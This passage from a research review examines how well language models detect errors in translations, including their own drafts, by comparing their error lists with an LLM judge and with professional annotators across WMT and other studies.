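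Both estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can check without the lists. Still, they suggest that the lowest score in DeepSeek-V3's row is the most informative. The model seems to detect some of the same errors as the judge, at a rate well above chance, but only about one in eight by the strictest rule.

The published results also don't include a breakdown by category, severity or language pair. They show how much agreement on category contributes to the total, but not whether a model agrees with the judge more often about mistranslations than about awkward phrasing. Tan and colleagues also didn't run the judge twice on the same drafts. If two runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed at an F1 of 0.4, for example, 0.059 would look less bad than it does against a perfect score.

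### The judge and the professional translators

All of these scores treat the judge's list as the correct one. The evidence for MQM-FSP comes from Domhan and Zhu, who tested it against human MQM annotations for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Annotating one sentence at a time kept the number of marked errors stable as documents got longer, and on long documents it brought the marked spans closer to the human ones. A version with Claude 3.5 ranked 82% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as the human annotators did, and a version with GPT-4o ranked 86% in the same order.

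There are a few reasons to be careful about relying on those tests here. They didn't include four of Tan and colleagues' seven language pairs. The prompt was also slightly different, because Domhan and Zhu had the judge list the errors before scoring the segment, while Tan and colleagues had it score first. Domhan and Zhu also note that the judge can't penalize the omission of a whole sentence, because it annotates one translated segment at a time.

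The professional translators' scores for the first drafts from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B offer a better check, and they are far lower than the judge's. DeepSeek-V3's drafts got 45.6 from the translators and 85.7 from the judge. Subtracting each score from 100 gives the penalty for errors:

| Drafts | Annotator | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Judge | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 14.3 |
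| DeepSeek-V3 | Translators | 27.1 | 8.6 | 18.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Judge | 4.9 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Translators | 26.2 | 11.2 | 20.3 | 58.2 |

The judge's penalties are points per 1,000 tokens. Tan and colleagues don't give the formula for the translators' scores, but it appears to be the same kind of sum, because in both cases the category penalties add up almost exactly to the total.

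If the scales are the same, the translators penalized DeepSeek-V3's accuracy errors about six times as heavily as the judge did, and its style and terminology errors about five times as heavily. The two penalized fluency errors almost equally. Heavier weights for major and critical errors, which would affect accuracy most, could explain some of the gap. So could differences in the categories, since the translators' guidelines count wrong register as a style error, while the judge's prompt counts it as a fluency error. Neither seems enough to explain a fivefold difference in style and terminology, where errors are usually minor.

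The most likely explanation is that the translators marked many more errors than the judge. Their instructions were to annotate all noticeable errors, and they compared four or five translations of each passage side by side, which probably makes weaknesses easier to see. If they marked three times as many errors as the judge, their list for DeepSeek-V3 would be about as long as the model's own. The difference in list length would then barely limit F1, and some of the 1,747 entries with no match in the judge's list might match entries in the translators'. But the translators may instead have marked different errors altogether, in which case agreement would stay low. Without their error lists, we can't use the low agreement with the judge to estimate agreement with experts.

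The number of errors found in a text depends on which model checks it. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, seven models checked the same 4,031 English–German translations after a first round of corrections. GPT-OSS-120B flagged 5% of them as still containing errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 32%, the most of the seven, even though it had written the corrected versions itself. This fits the pattern in Tan and colleagues' results, but the closely related Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 22%, so these two models may simply flag more errors in any text.

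The version of the paper that Tan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 has the same overlap table and description of the matching. In the accompanying *Responsible NLP Checklist*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) answered "no" when asked whether they had used or created artifacts such as code or datasets. They do not appear to have released the error lists publicly, so other researchers probably can't rescore them or compare them with the translators' annotations. The checklist also describes the annotators as internal, whereas the paper describes them as professional translation vendors.

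### Missing comparisons

Language models could overlap little with the judge because they are poor annotators in general, or because they are reviewing their own work. To find out which, Tan and colleagues would have needed to have each model diagnose the other models' drafts too. If DeepSeek-V3's list of errors for a Qwen draft agreed with the judge no better than its list for its own draft, the low overlap wouldn't be due to the model reviewing its own work.

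This kind of design is practical at a large scale. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models translate sentences from parliamentary records in six language directions, then had each model evaluate all seven models' translations. This produced 294,000 pieces of feedback, one seventh of them from models evaluating their own work. But they measured the quality of the revised translations, and didn't compare the feedback with an independent list of errors.

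*ACT as Human* (2025) compares a model's ability to find its own errors with chance and with other models, though on a different task. GPT-4o answered questions about medical images and got about 70% right. It and five other models then tried to pick out the wrong answers for humans to correct, with a fixed number of human checks. GPT-4o found 160 of its own errors, about as many as the other models, which found between 149 and 170, and well above the 85 found by choosing answers at random.

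Results from reasoning tasks are less favourable. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when it critiqued its own reasoning than when it critiqued other models'. Without the same comparison for translation, it's unclear which of the two results better applies to Tan and colleagues' models.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the errors a translation model finds in its own draft with human annotations of that draft. The closest, *Diagnose, Then Repair*, reports strong agreement between a model's diagnoses and human MQM annotations on both error spans and severities in translations of e-commerce texts. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those drafts, and Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and stronger model, diagnosed them with the help of similar translations retrieved from a database. A model reviewing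 its own draft without that help might do considerably worse.

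## How closely do models match experts, and experts each other?

Several studies have had models mark errors in translations from many different systems, not specifically the models' own, and compared the results with experts' annotations. In most of these studies, at least two experts annotated each text, so the models' agreement with experts can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. Agreement between experts is fairly low, because two professionals often mark different errors in the same translation.

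### Four models and repeated expert annotation

Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, published the broadest of these comparisons in October 2026. They used three collections of expert annotations:

| Collection | Language pairs | Scheme | Expert rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23 | 2 | MQM | 3 |
| Web pages (Apple's own, unpublished) | 70 | MQM | 2 |
| WMT25 | 14 | ESA | 2 |

Most segments are a paragraph or longer, and the English ones in WMT23 average 144 words. The web collection came from different annotators on a different platform, so a result that appears in both MQM collections is unlikely to be peculiar to one group of annotators.

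The four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They received an adapted version of the experts' instructions but no worked examples, because examples hadn't improved agreement. Almaghout and colleagues switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, so the results probably understate what the best models can do.

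For the marked spans, they calculated F1 for every pair of expert rounds and for every pairing of a model with an expert round, then averaged the two groups separately. To test whether a gap between the two averages could be an accident of which texts were in the collection, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the source texts and recalculated both averages on each one. They called a gap significant if such an accident was less than 5% likely. A few of the significant gaps below are still tiny.

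### Location

On WMT23, the experts score 0.51 and the models score 0.39 to 0.44. These scores measure agreement only on where the errors are. All four models score significantly below the experts, but they reach 76% to 86% of the experts' score.

The gap depends partly on how much text each annotator marks. When Almaghout and colleagues counted shared characters instead of matched errors, the experts scored 0.43 and Gemini 0.39. GPT-OSS, the best of the four under the one-character rule, dropped from 0.44 to 0.31. Its marks seem to overlap the experts' marks quite often but to cover much more or much less text.

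Perrella and colleagues scored experts and models together using MPP, the measure they recommend. Each translation had three sets of expert annotations. They treated one set as correct and scored the other two against it, as if they were detectors. The table gives F1 for four test sets.

| Test set | Two experts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
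| English–German, 2022 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| English–German, 2023 | 0.37, 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

(Each "expert" is a pool of annotators who shared the work, but three different people annotated each translation.)

The last two rows use the same WMT23 annotations as Almaghout and colleagues. Under MPP the experts average 0.39 on them instead of 0.51, and GPT-OSS averages 0.32 instead of 0.44. GPT-OSS scores about 0.07 below the experts in both cases, even though the two teams used different prompts. The gap therefore seems fairly reliable for this model and these texts, but the absolute level of agreement depends heavily on the measure.

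The experts scored clearly higher than the models on English–German, but barely higher on the other two language pairs. On Chinese–English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.49, higher than either expert's, and a recall of 0.34, lower than either's. It probably marked fewer errors than the experts did. Qwen3-235B showed the opposite pattern on the 2022 English–German set, with a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.39. The over-reporting that Tan and colleagues found in self-diagnoses therefore doesn't occur with every model and every text.

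Models look better when researchers compare only the total scores. Perrella and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on the same data, in which automatic systems consistently matched or beat human annotators at scoring translations. They attribute this to errors that cancel out in the score. If a model misses a real major error and reports a spurious one elsewhere, the MQM score stays the same, but the error list is wrong in two places. A model needs the list to revise a text, so good results on scores are weak evidence that its list is usable.

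### Severity and category

The next table gives Almaghout and colleagues' results by severity and category. An error now matches only if both annotators also gave it the same severity (in the severity rows) or category (in the category rows).

| Errors compared | WMT23: experts | WMT23: four models | 70 pairs: experts | 70 pairs: four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by location only | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
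| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.09 |
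| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.08–0.10 |

For major errors on WMT23, three of the four models come within 0.04 of the experts' F1. For minor errors, the best model has about half the experts' F1. Almaghout and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each annotator's counts of major and minor errors per segment. They note that minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, since good translations differ mostly in their minor errors. The same should apply to a loop run by a strong model, because most of the errors in its drafts are likely to be minor ones, on which models and experts agree least.

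Models do best on mistranslation. On WMT23, GPT-OSS agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, and the other three models are slightly below that level. This is a good result for the models because mistranslation is the most common category in both MQM collections and probably the most important. Models also come close to the expert level on grammar, but only because the experts barely agree with each other on it.

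The opposite is true of punctuation, where the experts agree with each other moderately well but the models hardly agree with them. A professional knows and applies the house rules for German quotation marks, whereas a model focused on meaning may not list such errors, or may mark different ones. For awkward style, two of the models score 0.01 and 0.02 on WMT23, compared with 0.19 for the experts.

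The zeros for rare categories are harder to interpret. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that these errors are underrepresented in the models' training data. The models may also have found some of them but labeled them differently. The instructions list more than 20 categories, and a model that marks an untranslated word as a mistranslation gets no credit for finding it. In a rare category, a few such mismatches would be enough to produce a zero. Experts also score below 0.10 on several rare categories, including inconsistent terminology (0.01) and currency format (0.04).

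### When a model agrees with experts better than they agree with each other

On the 70 language pairs, Gemini slightly outscores the experts on major errors (0.24 against 0.20) and mistranslations (0.30 against 0.29). Both differences are statistically significant, but the second is far too small to matter. The models can't have seen these annotations in training, because the collection has never been public, but they may have seen those in WMT23.

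The result owes a lot to how little the experts agree here. For overall MQM scores, Almaghout and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha and compared each model with the experts one language pair at a time:

| Model | Pairs where it agrees better with experts than they do with each other | Pairs where it agrees worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 38 |
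| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 12 |

Of the 25 language pairs where Gemini comes out ahead, 20 don't involve English, such as German–Japanese or Portuguese–Chinese. Experts agree with each other much less on these pairs than on pairs with English. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that the annotators for these pairs had weaker expertise or training.

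A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other because one round of annotation is poor. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the two rounds of expert annotation agreed no better than chance, or worse. Gemini agreed fairly well with one round and badly with the other. Its average agreement was higher than the experts' because every comparison between experts involved the bad round. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a reason to use models to flag suspicious annotations, but warn against reading it as evidence that models can replace experts. That seems right to me for the Hindi and Thai data, where agreement between experts is too low to be a meaningful standard.

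### WMT25 and the wrong kind of Arabic

On the WMT25 data, which use ESA, the gap between models and experts is wider:

| Errors compared | Experts | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| All, by location only | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| All, by shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Major | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Omission | 0.20 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Segments without errors | 0.47 | 0.05–0.37 |

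The 0.05 in the last row is the score for DeepSeek-V3.1, which also scored 0.00 on error-free segments in both MQM collections. The most likely explanation is that it almost never returned an empty list. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, listed three times as many errors in its own drafts as the judge did, so this family of models may over-report errors regardless of who wrote the text.

The experts' lead in this table may be somewhat exaggerated. Perrella and colleagues declined to use the repeated WMT25 annotations as a human baseline because there is no guarantee that two different people made them. If the same person sometimes annotated a translation twice, agreement would be higher than between two different annotators.

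A few language pairs also have an outsized effect, most clearly English–Egyptian Arabic, where the models missed that most of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. Alpha between the experts was above 0.90 in every domain, but alpha between the models and the experts was negative. An expert who sees the wrong variety marks the whole segment as one error. A model that marks a single word in that segment gets full credit under the one-character rule but very little when characters are counted. This probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows.

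Lavie and colleagues tested this weakness in another way. They measured how well the second expert and the automatic systems could identify the translations that the first expert had scored below 10 out of 100. For each automatic system, they used the cut-off score that gave the highest F1. On Egyptian Arabic, the second expert had an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude 4. If about 60% of the translations are in the wrong variety, flagging every translation would give an F1 of about 0.75, barely below Claude 4's. On Icelandic, where the wrong language was not the main problem, both models slightly outscored the second expert.

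This could seriously impair self-diagnosis, because a model that translates into the wrong language variety without recognising the mistake will list small corrections to a text that needs retranslating.

### The shared task on error spans

WMT also runs a competition to build systems that detect error spans. Almaghout and colleagues summarise the 2025 results as 9–13% for the best systems and 47% for human annotators. The findings paper by Lavie and colleagues supports the conclusion that humans score higher, but both figures need correcting.

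The 9% and 13% are the lowest and highest scores among the three teams' main entries, all based on language models. The winner, GemSpanEval, scored 13.5%, followed by AIP with 11.6% and AutoLQA with 9.1%. Two versions of XCOMET, an older neural network trained to detect errors, served as baselines and scored 12.1% and 12.6%, so only GemSpanEval beat them.

The 47% is the average printed in the findings, but the 14 language-pair scores printed above it average 40%. They range from 12% for English–Japanese to 93% for English–Maasai. In four of the pairs, many translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, or were otherwise unusable, and experts often marked whole segments. The measure counts characters, so these segments weigh heavily. Separating the four pairs gives a rather different picture:

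| Language pairs | Second expert | GemSpanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Serbian | 72% | 20% |
| The other ten | 27% | 10% |
| All 14 | 40% | 13% |

A high F1, like the one for Maasai, can mean little. If nearly all of the text is wrong, two annotators who mark whole segments will overlap almost perfectly. Yet Almaghout and colleagues found a remarkably low alpha between the experts' quality scores for Maasai.

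On the ten more ordinary pairs, the second expert still scored well above the automatic systems, but only reached 27%. For Japanese and Chinese, the second expert scored only 12%, and the AIP system came close with 10% and 9%. No automatic system beat the second expert on any of the 14 pairs.

The findings are less reliable on whether the systems report too many errors or too few. AIP's developers told their model to mark only errors it was confident about, which should make precision higher than recall, but the findings report 10% precision and 20% recall. For the two language pairs annotated with MQM, they report about 7% precision and 34% recall. Perrella and colleagues rescored the same entry on those pairs with MPP and got 35% precision and 10% recall. The measures differ, but the precision and recall columns may simply be swapped in the findings, which wouldn't affect F1.

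The annotation scheme matters too. When Perrella and colleagues rescored the submitted systems, average precision was 22% against MQM annotations and 10% against ESA annotations. Different language pairs may explain part of the gap, but ESA annotators also tend to mark fewer errors, so more of the errors a system reports have no match.

These figures are now a year old. The WMT26 (2026) task description lists newer baselines, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but scores from the two years can't be compared directly because of the switch to MPP. The WMT26 human annotations come from a contrastive form of ESA. This could raise agreement between annotators, since Almaghout and colleagues cite research in which annotators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side.

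Lavie, Perrella and colleagues presented the new findings in Budapest in October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives their subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that smaller open models have caught up with larger ones but doesn't indicate how close either is to the experts. The 2026 results should replace the 2025 ones as the measure of current systems.

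### A stronger model on shorter texts

In a 2026 ACL conference paper, Thellmann and colleagues got a much better result from a newer model. They used questions from English benchmarks, such as school science and maths problems, that the translation service DeepL had translated into other European languages. Professional linguists annotated 25 items in each of nine languages. The models' prompt included examples in several languages.

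| Annotator | Span F1 with the expert | Character F1 with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.2's 0.55 is higher than the 0.51 between experts on WMT23, even though it was measured with a stricter matching rule. The texts can't have been trivially easy, because the other models did badly on them. The choice of model therefore seems to matter a lot, perhaps more than anything else in these studies.

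We can't yet conclude that GPT-5.2 annotates like an expert. Each language had only one annotator, so there is no agreement between experts to compare it with. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, but with one annotator and 25 items per language, that range could reflect the language, the annotator or chance. Thellmann and colleagues also checked some of the human spans against errors proposed by language models. If they corrected any spans as a result, agreement would have gone up.

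In some of the disagreements, which were checked by hand, annotators often differed about what counts as a translation error. For example, one English question has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. An annotator may or may not mark this as a translation error. About 8% of the spans marked by human annotators, 6% of GPT-5.2's and 14% of Mistral-Large's coincided with oddities of this kind in the source. GPT-5.2 also missed some subtle differences in meaning.

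*LLMs as Span Annotators* is closer to the WMT results. Almaghout and colleagues report that it used part of the WMT24 data and found that human annotators consistently agreed more with each other than with models. Their own study found the same overall, with exceptions for some models, categories and languages.

Most of this evidence comes from news, literature, social media and web pages. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues argue in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier comparisons across subject areas often changed the annotators or the translation systems along with the subject, which makes the effects hard to separate. To avoid this, they collected 18,800 human error-span annotations from several annotators. Subject area seems to matter in the WMT25 data. On literary texts, the kind Tan and colleagues used, Gemini agreed with the experts' scores significantly better than the experts agreed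 with each other in 4 of 12 language pairs, and significantly worse in 6. On news, Gemini's agreement was significantly better in 1 of 14 pairs and significantly worse in 6.

### What expert disagreement does to the target

If experts overlap with each other at 0.51, no list can be expected to reach 1 against any one of them. A simple model gives an idea of the limit. Suppose each expert finds a share $q$ of the real errors, independently of the other, and never marks anything spurious. Two experts then match each other with an F1 of $q$. A perfect list includes everything an expert marked, so its recall is 1, but only a share $q$ of its entries have a match:

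$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

With $q = 0.51$, the perfect list scores 0.68. The score is the same if the experts find every real error but only 51% of each expert's marks are real errors, provided no two experts make the same false mark. Experts also differ in less random ways, for example in how readily they mark matters of taste as errors, so 0.68 is only a rough guide.

A model could therefore score above the human level by being better than the experts. In most of these comparisons, models score below that level, so disagreement among experts partly explains why models fall short of a perfect score, but not why they score lower than experts. The gap between models and experts is small for mistranslations and major errors, large for minor errors and punctuation, and very large when the whole text is in the wrong variety of a language. GPT-5.2's result suggests that the gap may also be smaller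 for the newest models.

Experts would also score much lower under the strictest rule Tan and colleagues used, so none of these figures can be compared directly with the 0.06 to 0.11 they found for self-diagnosis. The experts' F1 with category included is roughly an average of the category figures, weighted by how common each category is, so on WMT23 it can't be much above the 0.37 for mistranslation. Adding severity and the overlap threshold might lower it to about 0.2, but nobody has measured this.

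Even if agreement between experts were only 0.2, the models' self-diagnoses would fall well short of it. But researchers would need to score two experts and a self-diagnosis on the same drafts under the same rule to measure the actual gap.

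## Is a reported error that the expert did not mark a false alarm?

DeepSeek-V3 reported 1,747 errors in its own translations that had no match in the judge's list. Precision counts them all as false alarms. Some surely are, but a report can also go unmatched because the judge overlooked a real error, or because the two lists describe the same problem with different labels or spans.

### Three kinds of unmatched report

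In an invented example, the German source is "Frau Weber leitet die Sitzung. Sie beginnt um halb acht, eventuell auch später." This means "Ms Weber is chairing the meeting. It starts at half past seven, possibly later." The model's draft is "Mr Weber is chairing the meeting. It starts at half past eight, eventually later." An expert marks two errors in the draft, and the model reports four.

| Model's report | Expert's mark | Result |
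|---|---|---|
| "half past eight": accuracy | "half past eight": accuracy | Match |
| "eventually": style | "eventually": accuracy | Same problem, different category |
| "Mr": accuracy | None | Real error that the expert missed |
| "chairing": terminology | None | False alarm |

If a match requires the same category and overlapping words, precision is 1/4 = 0.25. The three unmatched reports all lower it equally. Yet three of the four reports point to real errors, and a model that acted on the one about "Mr" would fix an error the expert did not mark.

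Recall helps to tell them apart. The different label for "eventually" leaves the expert's mark unmatched, so it lowers recall too. For DeepSeek-V3, only 469 of the judge's errors had no match, so with one-to-one matching, at most 469 of the model's 1,747 unmatched reports can be the same errors under another label. At least 1,278 must be false alarms, errors the judge missed, or repeats of an error the model had already listed.

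There is good evidence that models raise false alarms. Thellmann and colleagues checked a small set of disagreements by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-4 and Mistral-Large sometimes marked plausible translations of multiple-choice answers as mistranslations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) covers 500 translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, which its author labelled as valid, minor errors or major errors. A panel of language models flagged 185 of the 190 that the author considered wrong, but also 102 that the author considered valid.

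Of those 102 errors, the panel had rated 96 as minor and 6 as major. The author rejected 56% of the panel's 170 minor errors but only 5% of its 117 major ones. The major errors a model reports may therefore deserve much more trust than the minor ones, but this rests on one person's labels, and whether something is a minor error or a legitimate variant is partly a matter of judgment.

There is also good evidence that people miss real errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise other models' answers. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", though they also reported bugs that didn't exist. For translation, *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* reports that all the models tested were stricter than the human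 annotators, and often more sensitive to subtle errors.

### Experts revising an existing list

If experts miss many errors, they should find more on a second look. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested this at Google with professional translators and news texts from WMT23 in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). Three translators marked the errors in each document from scratch. One then revised their own list, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised lists from automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro.

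The table gives the changes as a percentage of the errors already on the list, first for Chinese–English and then for English–German.

| Change | Own list | Another expert's list | Automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11%, 10% | 25%, 21% | 29%, 25% |
| Changed | 8%, 6% | 13%, 12% | 23%, 28% |
| Added | 30%, 41% | 59%, 55% | 174%, 202% |

When the translators revised their own lists, they deleted about one error and added three or four for every ten already there. A single pass by an expert therefore misses many errors by that expert's own standards. The translators deleted marks from automatic systems only slightly more often than a colleague's marks, so many of the errors the systems reported seem to have been credible.

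These systems reported few errors, though. In the first round, the translators marked 2.7 times as many, which is why the additions to the automatic lists are so large. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, listed far more errors than its judge did, so a larger share of its reports could be false.

The translators might also have kept false errors because they were already on the screen. To control for this, Riley and colleagues didn't tell the translators where each list of errors came from, and they planted false major errors on random words that none of the three original annotators had marked. The translators deleted 82% of the planted errors in Chinese–English and 71% in English–German. They kept 13% and 25% unchanged, respectively, though one English–German translator kept 79%.

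The deletion rates in the table therefore probably understate how many marks were false. If ordinary false alarms were as easy to spot as the planted ones, and the translators deleted only false alarms, about 35% of the automatic marks and 30% of the other experts' marks were false. The true figures could be higher, because plausible false alarms are harder to spot than random ones, or lower, because translators sometimes delete real errors too.

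Riley and colleagues had no correct list to measure quality against, so they checked whether revision brought separate groups of translators closer together. Character F1 between two unrevised lists was 0.31 for Chinese–English and 0.32 for English–German. It rose to 0.36 and 0.39 between a list revised by its own author and one revised by a different translator. Character F1 tends to rise when both sides mark more text, so this isn't conclusive by itself. But the groups also agreed more often on which of two translations was better (up from 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from 0.57 to 0.66 for English–German), which makes a real improvement more likely.

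Starting from an automatic list also helped. In English–German, translators who started from one had a character F1 of 0.43 with a revised human list, compared with 0.37 for those who started from scratch. The comparison lists came from human annotations, so keeping an automatic system's false alarms without checking them would probably have lowered the 0.43.

### Three times as many errors, or three times as many suggestions?

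Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found a much larger effect. They gave professional translators English–German translations in which GPT-4 had highlighted possible errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks before scoring each segment. Their final annotations had 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 from annotators who saw no suggestions.

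Translators marked three times as many errors when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4 alone had suggested 1.51 errors per segment, so a translator who accepted every suggestion without reading the text would also have tripled the count. The increase therefore doesn't show that the suggestions helped people find three times as many errors, though Almaghout and colleagues summarise it as an increase in recall.

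Zouhar and colleagues checked whether the translators were still reading. They inserted nonsense into some translations, such as "squirrels are never" in a sentence about a meeting, and made sure the suggestions didn't highlight it. The translators with suggestions marked 71% of these insertions, compared with 56% for annotators without them. They also made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so the suggestions don't seem to have made them careless.

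The 56% also matters for precision. Annotators working alone left 44% of the nonsense unmarked, yet they scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases. They probably noticed many of the errors they didn't mark. So when an error is unmarked, the annotator didn't necessarily overlook it or consider it acceptable.

Other results suggest some anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Translators accepted 84% of the suggestions in documents just before a damaged one and 73% just after it. A damaged document doesn't make the suggestions in the next one worse, so some of these decisions seem to have depended on trust in the model. Translators also agreed more on scores computed from the marked errors (the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67), which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to the shared suggestions.

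Unlike Riley and colleagues, they planted no false suggestions, so we can't tell from their data how many the translators would have accepted. They also advise against using such annotations to evaluate error detectors, because the annotations are biased towards the detector that supplied the suggestions. The tripling most likely has two causes. Unaided annotators clearly leave real errors unmarked, and some of the extra marks are probably false alarms that the translators accepted.

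### When annotators are noisy

When a model is compared with only one expert, a disagreement may be the model's mistake or the expert's lapse. Schmidt and colleagues studied this problem by using CD-ESA, their collection of human error annotations covering news and two technical subjects, to test metrics that automatically score translations.

Most of the metrics' apparent robustness on unfamiliar subjects disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for variation among the annotators. Before that, the metrics seemed to cope well, with agreement with humans of up to 0.69 on individual segments. Averaging several people's annotations raised agreement between humans by up to 0.11. On chemistry texts, humans agreed with each other at 0.96, while the metrics reached only 0.78 to 0.83. The researchers recommend always reporting human agreement alongside metric scores, because a score of 0.8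 looks good unless readers know that humans reached 0.96.

A reported error that no expert marked is probably a false alarm if experts nearly always agree about that kind of text. If they often disagree, a missing mark from one expert is weak evidence that the text is sound. CD-ESA can't show which individual reports are valid because nobody checked them afterward.

### Asking new experts

A direct test would have experts who didn't make the original annotation judge each error that only the model reported and each error that only the original expert marked, without knowing the source. If they accepted 60% of the model's errors and 65% of the expert's, for example, the model's extra errors would be nearly as credible as a professional's. Including a few made-up errors would show how often the judges accept false ones.

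All the reports would need the same format, since a long explanation could reveal that a model wrote it. It could also persuade the judge. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a researcher checked a model's labels after reading its reasons for them, and the paper acknowledges that this may have anchored the researcher to the model's framing. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) describes a useful precaution. Bilingual specialists first see only the source and the translation, and mark any serious error in meaning. Only afterwards do they judge the problems that a model has flagged, which in that study are errors in another model's reasoning. (A method called MQM-APE avoids human judges by testing whether correcting a reported error improves the text.)

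No published study appears to have done all of this for a model's diagnosis of its own translation. The closest study concerns peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to identify which criticisms matched, and corrected the totals for its error rate.

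About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the matched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated 58% of the correct unmatched criticisms as highly significant, compared with 64% of the correct matched ones.

The human reviews give even clearer evidence that an unmatched criticism can be correct. On average, a second human reviewer raised 26% of the first one's criticisms, so if the second review were the answer key, the first would have a precision of about 0.26. Yet the scientists judged that 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer were correct, as were 79% of those from its worst.

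Kim and colleagues' experiment falls short of the ideal design partly because the scientists could probably tell the AI criticisms from the human ones. The AI criticisms had a distinctive layout, with a claim followed by quotations and comments. Also, when two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because most criticisms were correct.

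Three smaller checks of unmatched model outputs gave very different results:

| Study | Unmatched outputs | Who judged them | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 26% of AI criticisms of scientific papers | Scientists in the same subfield | 82% |
| *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) | 25 answers flagged as containing an error | Human reviewers | 88% |
| *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) | 100 limitations of scientific papers | The researchers themselves | 67% |
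| *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) | 104 labels for biomedical concepts | The researchers themselves | 17% |

The 88% is high partly because the answer key listed only one planted error per answer, so any other real error counted as a false positive. Of the 67%, 40 percentage points were real limitations that the model described more narrowly than the answer key did. The other 27 were plausible limitations missing from the key, though the researchers admit that their judgment of these may be biased. The 17% comes from a task in which a model labels concepts in a passage instead of looking for errors, and the model often inferred more than the passage supported.

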